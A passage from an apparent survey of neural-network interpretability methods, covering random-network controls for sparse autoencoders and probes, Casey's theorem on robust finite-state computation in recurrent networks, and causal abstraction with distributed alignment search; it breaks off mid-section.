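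After completing the main experiment, Abdullah added the untrained control for transitions, the test of memory length, and a second set of transition probabilities. The second set gave the same decline from easy to hard. Late additions deserve some caution, since researchers can choose them after seeing the results, but the untrained control weakened Abdullah's own best result. The experiment is also limited to two-layer transformers and synthetic data. Abdullah gave k-means the true number of states and used the true labels in the matching step. An analyst of a large language model would have neither.

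### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers who study large language models look for features more often than for automaton states. Their main tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few items in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, stands for one concept. Because there are too many latents to inspect by hand, a language model often writes an explanation of each one from passages that activate it. A model then uses the explanation to judge which marked words in other passages activate the latent, and the latent's interpretability score measures how well the model does this.

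In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for trained and random weights overlapped at every layer they tested. The scores fell to near chance only when each word received a new random vector every time it occurred, so that the network's input no longer showed which words were repeated. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers.

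A plausible explanation is that language is sparse before any network processes it, because most words and topics are absent from most passages. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero entries and D is a matrix that packs them into fewer dimensions. Multiplying x by random weights W gives (WD)z, which is the same sparse list packed by a different matrix. An autoencoder can therefore recover the same items from the output. Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that random networks with nonlinear units may make their inputs look even sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

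They did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In later layers of the trained models, latents tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score cannot show that autoencoders have found learned computation, not that autoencoders learn nothing about trained models.

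Other measures separate trained from random models better. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes the same comparison on one layer of a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Autoencoders for the trained model did much better on most tests that use labelled concepts, only slightly better on the interpretability score, and worse on one test of how selectively they could disturb a concept. This comparison is tricky, though, because the untrained model's activations contain less information. A probe applied directly to them was 84% accurate, against 94% for the trained model.

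In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a method that looks for features in a model's raw dimensions separated trained models from random ones more clearly. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in randomly initialized copies. The unsupervised search found nothing in two of the random models and a single "feature" in the third, which grouped unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". The experiment used only one random seed, but it is good evidence that at least one method finds less in random networks than in trained ones.

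A trained network could have structure that the autoencoder's dictionary does not reflect, and randomizing the network does not test for this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In a separate experiment with 3,200 known features, three of the four designs they tried accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. These results bear more directly on the analyst's contribution than those from random transformers, because very different dictionaries scored almost equally well on the same network.

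### Choosing a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects similar false findings from most branches of interpretability, including the alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to random networks.

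They propose a formal test in which a researcher runs the same method on B randomized networks and counts how many, k, score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so with 100 randomized networks it can't fall below about 0.01. Unlike the salmon researchers' correction, this test also catches results that are far better than guessing but no better than those from a randomized network.

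Méloux and colleagues applied the test to linear probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Méloux and colleagues warn that this does not mean the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words, and random layers pass it on.

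Probes can recover the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, which some researchers have taken as a sign of an internal map of the world. In their third experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept a model's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in location from the word vectors alone and about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the end of the network their advantage was well beyond chance. This comparison isolates what the layers add, whereas randomizing the word vectors as well would have tested whether anything in the model had learned geography.

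How the weights are randomized can affect the result too. Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights, drawn to match the average and spread of the trained weights, resembled the trained models more closely than models at initialization did. They suspect this is because weights change in size during training. Some differences between trained and untrained networks may therefore reflect weight size more than any learned algorithm.

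Sometimes the most useful comparison is with a trained network that lacks the mechanism in question. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied Coconut, a method that trains a language model to reason by feeding hidden vectors back into itself instead of writing out its steps. Earlier researchers had interpreted these vectors as a search through a graph that keeps several routes open at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on the same schedule but without feedback. Removing the vectors lowered Coconut's accuracy on the graph task only from 98.0% to 97.8%. A comparison with an untrained network could not have shown that the pattern arises without feedback, because the pattern does depend on training.

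### What an untrained control settles

If a method does equally well on trained and untrained networks, its success is not evidence that the trained network has learned an algorithm, but the analyst has not necessarily invented the structure. In the easy version of Abdullah's experiment, the untrained networks scored 0.120 and the shuffled labels 0.379. Shuffling removes the relation between the clusters and the order in which the network visits them, so the large gap shows that the transitions are present in the untrained activations. They come from the architecture and the input, a third possible source of structure besides training and the analyst's choices. Using both controls allows an analyst to distinguish these sources.

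Designers may want the structure that an architecture imposes. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) studies networks with a built-in map of water flow. At gauges on the tidal edge of Miami-Dade County, untrained copies attributed about as much of the flooding to storm surge as trained networks did. That attribution may be physically sound, but it came from the engineers' design rather than from training. In a simulated system, by contrast, the networks ranked the effects of rain correctly only after training.

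Random networks can also compute new features from their inputs, as well as preserve them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable random network with one hidden layer makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. A probe for "A and B" can therefore succeed on an untrained network. To find out whether a trained network relies on that AND, a researcher has to change the AND's value inside the network and measure the effect on later computation.

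A trained network could also match an untrained one because the score is too coarse to reflect what training changed, as the interpretability score was for Heap and colleagues. Beating the control shows only that training made some difference the method can detect. In Abdullah's medium version, the trained networks' advantage is evidence of learned structure, but a score of 0.221 is still far from a match with the true transition matrix.

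How much an untrained control can explain also depends on the task. Clusters by recent symbols are enough for the Reber grammar, so finding its states in a trained network is weak evidence of learning. Such clusters fail for parity, because in a contracting network two long strings that differ only in their first symbol end at almost the same point, though one is even and the other odd. No small set of clusters can separate them, which is why reading parity from the storing system took so many boundaries. If a network has two tight clusters that track parity over long strings, training has changed how earlier inputs affect its state. Merrill and Tsilivis found another effect of training that random weights would not produce: the state space kept getting more compact after the network had learned its language perfectly.

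## When a network's own dynamics keep its states apart

To track parity over a long string, a recurrent network has to keep apart two histories that differ only in a symbol it read long ago, even though small errors, such as rounding, enter at every step. Theorists have shown that a network can do this only if its state space contains a solid region for each state of the automaton. In such a network, the regions exist whether or not an analyst draws them.

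### Conditions for behaving as an automaton

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (a DTRNN is a discrete-time recurrent neural network) sets out when a network behaves as a given finite-state machine. Each state q of the machine gets a region X_q of the network's state space, and four conditions must hold:

- Regions for different states do not overlap, though some of the state space may belong to no region.
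- The network's initial hidden vector lies in the region for the machine's initial state.
- If the machine goes from q to r on reading a, the network's map for a carries every point of X_q into X_r, or f_a(X_q) ⊆ X_r. This is closure.
- From every point of X_q, the network produces the output that the machine produces in q.

A correct start and closure together give a proof by induction. The network begins in the right region and every symbol takes it to the right next region, so it is in the right region after a string of any length, including untested strings.

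A network with one unit can compute parity if the input symbol sets the unit's weight. Let the unit's value h become tanh(2h) after a 0 and −tanh(2h) after a 1, where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Call h "even" if it is at least 0.5 and "odd" if it is at most −0.5. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, a 0 moves every even value above 0.76, and a 1 moves it below −0.76. If h starts at 0.8, the string 1101 produces the values −0.92, 0.95, 0.96 and −0.96, so the network ends in "odd". An error of up to 0.26 at every step could not push h out of the correct region.

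This map shrinks distances inside each region and stretches them near the boundary between regions. The points 0.5 and 1 move to 0.76 and 0.96, so the distance between them falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The points 0.1 and −0.1 move to about 0.2 and −0.2, so the distance between them grows from 0.2 to about 0.4. Untrained networks with small weights shrink distances everywhere.

The four conditions mostly restate the earlier equation for π in terms of regions, and they are nearly as permissive. They do not require a region to be an unbroken piece of the state space. The system that only stores its inputs meets all four conditions for the four-state machine that tracks parity and the latest bit, although its even values lie scattered among the odd ones.

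### Casey's theorem and its correction

Casey (1996) showed in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organize its state space to match the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. Each automaton state corresponds to a separate region with a nonempty interior, meaning that the region contains at least a small ball of hidden vectors. A point belongs to the region for state q if the network, started from that point, gives the same outputs as the automaton started in q. Once the outputs and the automaton are fixed, this definition determines the regions' boundaries, so the analyst does not choose them.

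"Robustly" means that the network still gives the right answers when noise moves its hidden vector by up to some fixed distance at every step. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain that the noise Casey had in mind included rounding errors on a digital computer.

To see why noise produces solid regions, suppose it can move the hidden vector to any point within a distance η. After a string that takes the automaton to state q, the network may be anywhere in a ball of radius η, and every point in that ball must lead to correct answers for all further input. The whole ball therefore belongs to the region for q. Balls for two different states cannot overlap, because some further string requires different answers from the two states, and a network at a shared point would have to give both.

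The same argument limits the number of states. If the state space is the interval from −1 to 1 and η is 0.1, at most ten such balls fit without touching. With N units, each disturbed by up to 0.1, the limit is 10^N. For 16 units this is ten thousand trillion, so a robust network must be a finite automaton, but it may have too many states for a person to read.

Casey also stated as a corollary that noisy networks with finitely many units can perform only finite-state computations. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen found two faults in the proof. Casey wrongly assumed that a bounded space can hold only finitely many separate sets with nonempty interiors. Infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6, and so on. Casey also borrowed from an argument that assumed the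 language was regular, which is what the corollary was supposed to establish.

The intervals in the counterexample shrink towards zero length, whereas noise of a fixed size gives every region a minimum size. In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, Casey (1998) agreed that the proof was incorrect but kept both conclusions, restating the theorem more generally and proving the corollary again.

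### The storing system under noise

Two strings of length n that differ only in their first symbol have opposite parity, but they leave the storing system x′ = (x + u)/2 at values only 1/2ⁿ apart. For strings of ten symbols the gap is 1/1,024, so noise of 0.001 is enough to turn one value into the other. Less noise only delays the failure until the strings are longer. The set of even values also has no interior, because every interval of x contains odd values. By Casey's theorem, the storing system cannot robustly track parity with any readout. On a computer, a single-precision number between 1/2 and 1 has 24 binary digits, so the system can begin to lose its oldest bits after 24 symbols.

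*On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) excludes the same labelling without mentioning noise. It compares dynamical systems using homomorphisms, which are maps from one state space onto another that satisfy the equation for π and are also continuous. Digit-counting is not continuous, because adding a 1 far enough along the binary expansion of 3/8 flips the label while changing x by as little as we like.

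However, requiring a labelling to be continuous is a weaker test than requiring it to withstand noise. If a system recorded each input string as a base-4 fraction with digits 1 and 3, every recorded value would have a gap around it, so any labelling of those values would be continuous. But the gaps would shrink as the strings grew longer, so noise of any fixed size would eventually cross them.

### Bounded and unbounded noise

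Maass and Orponen relax Casey's requirement that the network always answer correctly. They require only that its probability of being right stay above one half by some fixed margin, and they allow almost any realistic distribution of noise, including noise whose size depends on the network's current state. Under these conditions, a network can still recognize only regular languages. They also show that for every regular language there is a noise level η and a recurrent network that recognizes the language without error as long as the noise never exceeds η.

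That bound matters because Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so at each step it has a small chance of moving the hidden vector into the wrong region. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise can recognize a language only if, for some fixed r, the last r symbols of every long string determine whether it belongs to the language. Such a network cannot even recognize the strings that begin with 0, nor can it recognize parity, since in both cases changing the first symbol of a long string reverses the answer but leaves the last r symbols unchanged.

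Suppose noise moves a two-region parity network into the wrong region once every thousand steps on average. The network is right about 91% of the time after 100 symbols, 57% after 1,000, and barely more than half the time after 10,000. Most people would still say that it tracks parity, with occasional slips. The theorem about Gaussian noise concerns what a network can do on strings of unlimited length, and it doesn't show that the two regions are absent. Casey's assumption is more realistic for networks on digital computers, where rounding errors are bounded.

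Engineers can also use noise to create stable states. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes earlier work in which noise in the activation function and regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions) forced a recurrent network's units to work in an almost binary way.

### Correct answers without stable regions

Casey's theorem also predicts how a robust network behaves when it keeps reading the same symbol. If the automaton stays in one state when it reads *a*, the network must have an attractor for *a*, which is a set of hidden vectors that nearby vectors move toward as *a* repeats. In the one-unit parity network, repeated 0s bring h to about 0.957 or −0.957, depending on where it started, and repeated 1s make it alternate between these two values. A researcher can therefore look for attractors by repeating one symbol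 and tracking the hidden vector.

Tiňo and colleagues mapped these regions in several small networks without clustering. They covered the state space with a grid of hundreds of points in each direction and grouped the points from which the network gave the same outputs on a set of test strings. The regions were generally connected and had simple shapes. This is good evidence that some trained networks have the solid regions the theorem describes, at least on simple tasks.

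Another network in the same study had no such regions for some of its states. It was trained on a machine with four states, A to D. The symbol a leaves the machine's state unchanged, and the symbol b moves it one state forward until it reaches D. The training strings repeated a at most five times in states A, B and C, and the network, which had two state units, learned to process all of them correctly. But it had only two attractors for the symbol a, one for A and one for D.

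For B and C, the network relied on its hidden vector moving slowly near a saddle point, which attracts along one direction and repels along another. The outputs stayed correct for eight a's after a single b, and for ten after two b's. With more a's, the hidden vector drifted from the region for B towards D, and from the region for C towards A. A third attractor appeared around the 138th round of training but vanished in the 322nd. A similar network with three state units formed all four attractors and generalized correctly.

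On a harder machine with seven states, a network with six state units had attractors for three of the states after training on 3,500 strings. The other four broke down after 5, 8, 27 and 40 repetitions of the symbol that should have left them unchanged.

An analyst who tested the two-unit network only on short strings could extract the correct four-state machine from it. This supports Kolen's charge that extraction can produce automata the network does not really contain. *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines* cites Casey's theorem as a more recent finding alongside this charge, and adds that an extracted automaton, if it is correct at all, is correct for strings of any length. The extracted machine may therefore handle long strings better than the network it came from. Casey's theorem answers Kolen's charge only for robust networks, and correct answers on short strings don't show that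 a network is robust.

### How hidden states merge during training

Casey's theorem describes a finished network but doesn't explain how training could produce one. Van Rossem and Saxe studied this in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, using the streaming parity task. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all strings of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after every round of training.

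At first the weights were small, and the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. Such a tree amounts to a lookup table and doesn't determine the outputs for longer strings. At about the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state, which made the automaton finite. The error on longer strings then fell suddenly, for all lengths at once. The network was correct on test strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any training string.

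The explanation depends on the map from hidden vectors to outputs being continuous. Suppose two strings should produce the same output, their hidden vectors are close, and the network's output for the first string is already correct. Moving the second vector towards the first then moves the second output towards the correct one. Training can therefore reduce the error by bringing the two vectors together, even though the training objective has no term that favors fewer states.

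Van Rossem and Saxe solved a simplified model of two nearby hidden vectors and found the squared distance D between them at the end of training:

D = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B measures how far the correct answers for the two strings differ over all the continuations in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of those continuations and with the initial difference between the network's outputs. If any correct answers differ, B is above zero and the vectors stay apart. If they all agree, B is zero and D is the larger of A and zero. The vectors therefore merge when the strings agree on every continuation and A is negative.

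In automata theory, two states are the same if they agree on all possible future outputs. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors merged, and every pair met this test. The mergers therefore matched the task's automaton without an analyst choosing which vectors to group.

For agreeing pairs, the model reduces to a rough condition for merging, C < N·G^(n−m). C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, N is the number of continuations in the data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G, which is below 1, is the average factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances in one step. If G is 1/2 and n is 0, the right-hand side is 8N for strings of three symbols and 256N for strings of eight. Longer strings therefore merge more easily, and so do strings in networks with small initial weights and plenty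 of data. The shrinking that produces clusters in untrained networks also helps a network learn a finite automaton later.

Some agreeing pairs never merged, so the final automaton had far more than the two states it needed. Standard minimization reduced it to the parity machine. An analyst who looks for exactly two clusters in such a network may therefore miss how its vectors are arranged, even though two states correctly describe its behaviour.

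The experiments also show that a perfect training score reveals little about what a network has learned. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the initial weights and the amount of data, and every network they trained fitted its training set. On strings of 100 symbols, however, accuracy jumped from 50%, the level of guessing, to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. The networks at 50% had kept a tree, and those at 100% had a finite automaton.

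Merged vectors do not establish closure, because the extraction treats two vectors as the same when they are close enough, and a small remaining difference could grow as the network reads more symbols. The tests on strings of 10,000 symbols make this unlikely for the parity network, because a difference that grew by only 1% per step would increase by a factor of about 10⁴³ and would probably have reached a boundary long before the end. The simplified model leaves out noise, regularization, and interactions between distant vectors. Still, networks trained on randomly generated automata gave similar results, so the effect does not depend on parity.

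### Extraction methods that check their own automaton

Some newer extraction methods look for conflicting transitions instead of always discarding the less common ones. When Ginn and colleagues' program splits a cluster to resolve a conflict, it rechecks the clusters that lead into that one, because the split can create new conflicts in them.

Ginn and colleagues also train the network to behave more like an automaton by penalizing the spectral norm of its weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A small spectral norm encourages attractors that consist of a single point, and they found that it made extraction more reliable. If the penalty is too strong, however, the network shrinks every distance, so it loses its early inputs and cannot track parity. This is less of a problem for inflecting words, because a word is short enough for the network to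 finish before it loses the grammatical tags at the beginning.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, adjust the resolution instead. They train small recurrent controllers that move over an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Some of these learned binary addition from 25 worked examples with numbers of at most three digits, and then passed every test on numbers of up to 5,000 digits. To extract an automaton, Papazov and colleagues proceed as follows:

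1. Run the controller on random inputs and record its hidden vectors.
2. Link every two vectors that are within a distance ε of each other, and treat each linked group as one state.
3. Merge states until the transitions are deterministic.
4. If a contradiction appears, halve ε and start again.

This procedure always ends with a consistent machine, because at a small enough ε every distinct vector can have its own state. Consistency with the recorded runs is therefore weak evidence by itself, much as it was for Putnam's labels. The evidence is stronger when the machine stays small and stops changing as new runs are added. In one example, the extracted graph stopped changing after 23 runs.

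Papazov and colleagues then proved that eight of their extracted machines carry out the intended algorithms on inputs of every length. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs and the researchers verified them. The proofs concern the extracted machines, so applying one to the neural controller requires an assumption they call graph stability, that no further run would change the extracted graph. This assumption serves the same purpose as closure. They support it with experiments, but a finite number of runs cannot prove it.

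### Networks that count

Some networks succeed at their task without any closed regions. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe networks that learned to predict strings of n a's followed by n b's, a language that no finite automaton can recognize. The network's hidden vector moves towards an attractor while it reads a's. It then moves away from a repeller, a point that pushes nearby states away, while the network reads b's. The network keeps count by how far the vector has moved. They compare this to winding up a spring in one dimension and unwinding it in another.

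The idea works with a single number x that starts at 1, halves with every a and doubles with every b. After n a's, x is 1/2ⁿ, and it returns to 1 after exactly n b's. Each of the values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on needs a different number of b's to return to 1, so an accurate partition must put each value in its own region. A finite partition has too few regions to do this, so it gives wrong predictions for long enough strings.

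This does not contradict Casey's theorem, because a counter of this kind is not robust. Noise of 0.001 can turn the value for nine a's into the value for ten. The theorem also doesn't help an analyst decide in advance whether a network has closed regions or counts in this way. Blair and Pollack's network for their second task, for instance, had apparently learned a language that no finite automaton can recognize, although three states would have been enough.

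Wiles and colleagues doubt that robustness should decide how we describe a network. A computer with finite memory is strictly a finite-state machine, but it has so many states that it is more useful to think of it as a Turing machine with a memory limit. Similarly, people make mistakes with deeply nested sentences, but linguists still describe their grammar as allowing any depth. An automaton with 22 states could accept exactly the strings with n from 0 to 10. If a network trained on those strings also handles larger values of n, and makes mistakes more often as n grows, we can explain both facts by describing the network as a counter, but not by listing the 22 states. Robust regions are therefore good evidence for an automaton, but their absence doesn't mean that a network has no algorithm.

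### Proof and testing

Tests can establish that a network is equivalent to an automaton if the network's number of states has a known limit. If two automata with m and n states disagree on some string, they disagree on one of length at most m + n − 2. If a researcher knew that a network had at most 100 states, correct answers on every string of up to 100 symbols would prove that it computes parity for all lengths. But a useful limit is hard to know. A network on a digital computer has finitely many states, but 11 units with 32 bits each allow about 10¹⁰⁶ of them.

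A machine that fails only on long inputs need not be much larger than a correct one. Papazov and colleagues constructed a machine that adds correctly for all numbers within the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones. It uses 14 states, compared with 11 for the correct machine. Their trained controllers avoided this particular error, but the training examples alone did not rule it out. They also proved that, for controllers with an unlimited grid, no general procedure can determine a test length that is always sufficient.

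A researcher can sometimes prove closure by calculating where a whole region goes, rather than following individual points. Bugaud, in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, looks for a set of hidden vectors that the network never leaves on any input, and from which it always answers correctly by some margin. One of the paper's methods verified 109 of 110 trained models with up to 70 hidden units. But such a set can exist only if the automaton has an accepting state that it never leaves once it enters, as in a machine that checks whether a pattern has occurred yet. Parity has no such state, because every 1 changes the answer. The one-unit parity network shows that closure can still be proved for parity by using two regions, each of which the network maps into the other when it reads a 1.

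A network's architecture also determines whether it can have robust states. The flip-flop language requires a network to remember the last stored bit while ignoring other symbols. According to *Metric Automata Theory*, state space models, a widely used family of recurrent networks, cannot robustly recognize this language, but xLSTM, another recurrent architecture, can.

Casey's theorem does not cover transformers because they have no map that repeatedly takes one hidden state to the next. Two hidden vectors that coincide in a transformer can separate as more text arrives, since later layers have direct access to the earlier symbols. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction with remainders and found no clear merging in its hidden vectors, but they did find a similar pattern of splitting and merging in its attention matrix, the table of weights that determines how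 much each position draws on every other. They could not explain how such merging would produce an algorithm, and they cite earlier work in which transformers failed to compute parity on strings of arbitrary length.

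## The proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

In transformers, and in networks that compute an answer in one pass without updating a state, researchers usually look for the variables of an algorithm, such as "the first two items are equal", instead of the states of an automaton. They test a proposed match with interventions, based on a theory called causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues proved that these tests are too easy to pass if the analyst may use any invertible function to find the variables.

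### An equality circuit in a small network

Geiger and colleagues explain causal abstraction with a circuit that compares two pairs of items. Its four inputs, A1 to A4, are each 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ, and B2 compares A3 and A4 in the same way. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. On the input 1011, the first pair differs and the second pair matches, so B1 is 0, B2 is 1 and C is 0.

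The circuit is a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides one of these rules. If somebody sets B1 to 1 while the input stays at 1011, B1 no longer depends on A1 and A2, and C changes to 1.

Geiger and colleagues match this circuit to a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit adds up weighted values from the layer before it and replaces a negative total with 0, a function called ReLU. The first hidden layer contains

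h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

If x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0. If they differ, one of these units is 1 and the other is 0. The sum p = h1 + h2 is therefore 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and q = h3 + h4 gives the same information about the second pair. The second hidden layer contains ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output is

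y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

This is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches, and 0 otherwise.

The network has no single unit for B1 or B2, so the analyst uses a pair of units for each. B1 counts as 1 if h1 and h2 are equal, and B2 counts as 1 if h3 and h4 are equal. C counts as 1 if y is 0. The analyst ignores the second hidden layer, which corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

To test the match, the analyst uses interchange interventions. The network processes a base input, but some of its units take the values they would have had on a different input, called the source:

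| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input 1011 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Source input 0001 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base input with h1 and h2 from the source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the circuit, the same swap takes B1 = 1 from the source and keeps B2 = 1 from the base, so C should be 1, which matches the network's output. The network gave 0 on both original inputs, so the swap can't simply have copied an output from one run to the other.

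Causal abstraction requires this agreement for every intervention that the analyst has matched. If i is an intervention on the network N, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm H, then

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)),

where τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The earlier condition on π had the same form, but it concerned input symbols instead of interventions. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that many definitions of abstraction in the literature are special cases of one such rule.

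The rule covers only values that the units can take on real inputs. If an experimenter set both h1 and h2 to 5, they would be equal, which normally indicates a matching pair. But p would then be 10, and if the second pair matched, y would be 0.1, so the network would behave as if the first pair differed. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows τ to leave such cases out.

### Variables spread across several units

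Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a network that computes AND. Its hidden layer rotates the input pair (x1, x2) by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8.

The hidden vector is (−0.34, 0.94) on the input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) on the input (1, 1). Its components sum to 0.60 and 1.88, so the network correctly outputs "false" and then "true". If h1 stands for the first input, as the analyst might assume, copying h1 from the second run into the first should have the same effect as changing the input to (1, 1). But the new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

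Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 exactly. If the analyst rotates both vectors back, copies the first coordinate, and rotates the result forward again, the hidden vector becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the network outputs "true". The AND algorithm fits the network perfectly in the rotated-back coordinates, but not in the ones the analyst tried first.

The rotation is a simple alignment map. Geiger and colleagues call any invertible change of variables a translation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) argues for allowing translations because an invertible one loses no information, so the models before and after it are in an important sense equivalent descriptions of one causal system. *Parasite Features* (2026) says that definitions with this translation step allow a network to encode information latently.

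Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much a translation can change. A second circuit solves the same equality task with variables D1 and D2 in place of B1 and B2. D1 compares the first pair of inputs but has no effect on the output. D2 computes the answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2.

An analyst can still translate this circuit into the first one by setting B1 equal to D1 and setting B2 to 1 if D1 and D2 are equal. On the input 1011, D1 and D2 are both 0, so B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, as in the first circuit. If the analyst changes B1 to 1 and translates back, D1 becomes 1, and D2 must also become 1 to keep B2 at 1. The output changes to 1, as it would in the first circuit, but only because translating back put a new final answer into D2. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that the second circuit doesn't really implement the first.

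### Distributed alignment search

Researchers don't know in advance which rotation will reveal a variable in a trained network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the alignment map φ from examples. The analyst picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable should have after the map. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a base input, and a source input for each variable to be changed.
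2. Run the algorithm on the base input with those variables set to their source values, and record its answer.
3. Run the network on the base input as far as the chosen layer. Apply φ to the hidden vector, replace the coordinates for each changed variable with those from its source run, and apply φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations.
4. Run the remaining layers, and adjust φ so that the network's answer becomes more like the algorithm's.

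The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The analyst then measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. If the task has two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50%. Méloux and colleagues explain that a perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

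Training depends only on the final answer. DAS does not separately check that the coordinates for B1 contain the value of B1, and a good score is supposed to be enough evidence that they do. The analyst also leaves some coordinates unassigned. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these as holding activity that doesn't affect behaviour, but DAS doesn't enforce this.

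Geiger, Wu and colleagues restricted φ to rotations. They trained a network on a version of the equality task and found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that computes the two equalities separately. They also obtained 100% for a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed by one word, and the algorithm's only intermediate variable recorded whether the first sentence's word entails the second's, as "dog" entails "mammal".

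Closer analysis showed that the variable identified as entailment consisted of two separate representations, one identifying each word, rather than a representation of the relation between them. The equality variables, by contrast, did not break down into representations of the individual items. Even with a simple rotation, then, a perfect score did not show whether the network had computed the variable by that layer or had only stored the information needed to compute it later.

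### What the theorem assumes

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. Their Theorem 1 makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed in a sequence, even if the list never ends. This is true of all finite texts, and of all images with a given number of pixels and colours.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never lead to the same hidden vector.
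3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network prefer it to all others.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. It needs at least one unit for each variable, in layers that follow the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answer as the algorithm on every ordinary input.

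If all five conditions hold, each layer has an alignment map under which the network's output matches the algorithm's after every interchange intervention. This includes interventions that swap several variables at once and those that copy values from runs that had already been altered.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption about lost information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies this assumption with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Other networks can lose information because ReLU turns every negative total into 0. Some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, which breaks the assumption about reachable answers, but earlier research found that this is rare in practice.

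### How to build the map

Suppose a network solves the four-input equality task, and one of its hidden layers has three units and a different hidden vector for each of the sixteen inputs. The analyst wants B1 in the first coordinate and B2 in the second, and leaves the third one spare. In this small case, the construction in the proof works as follows:

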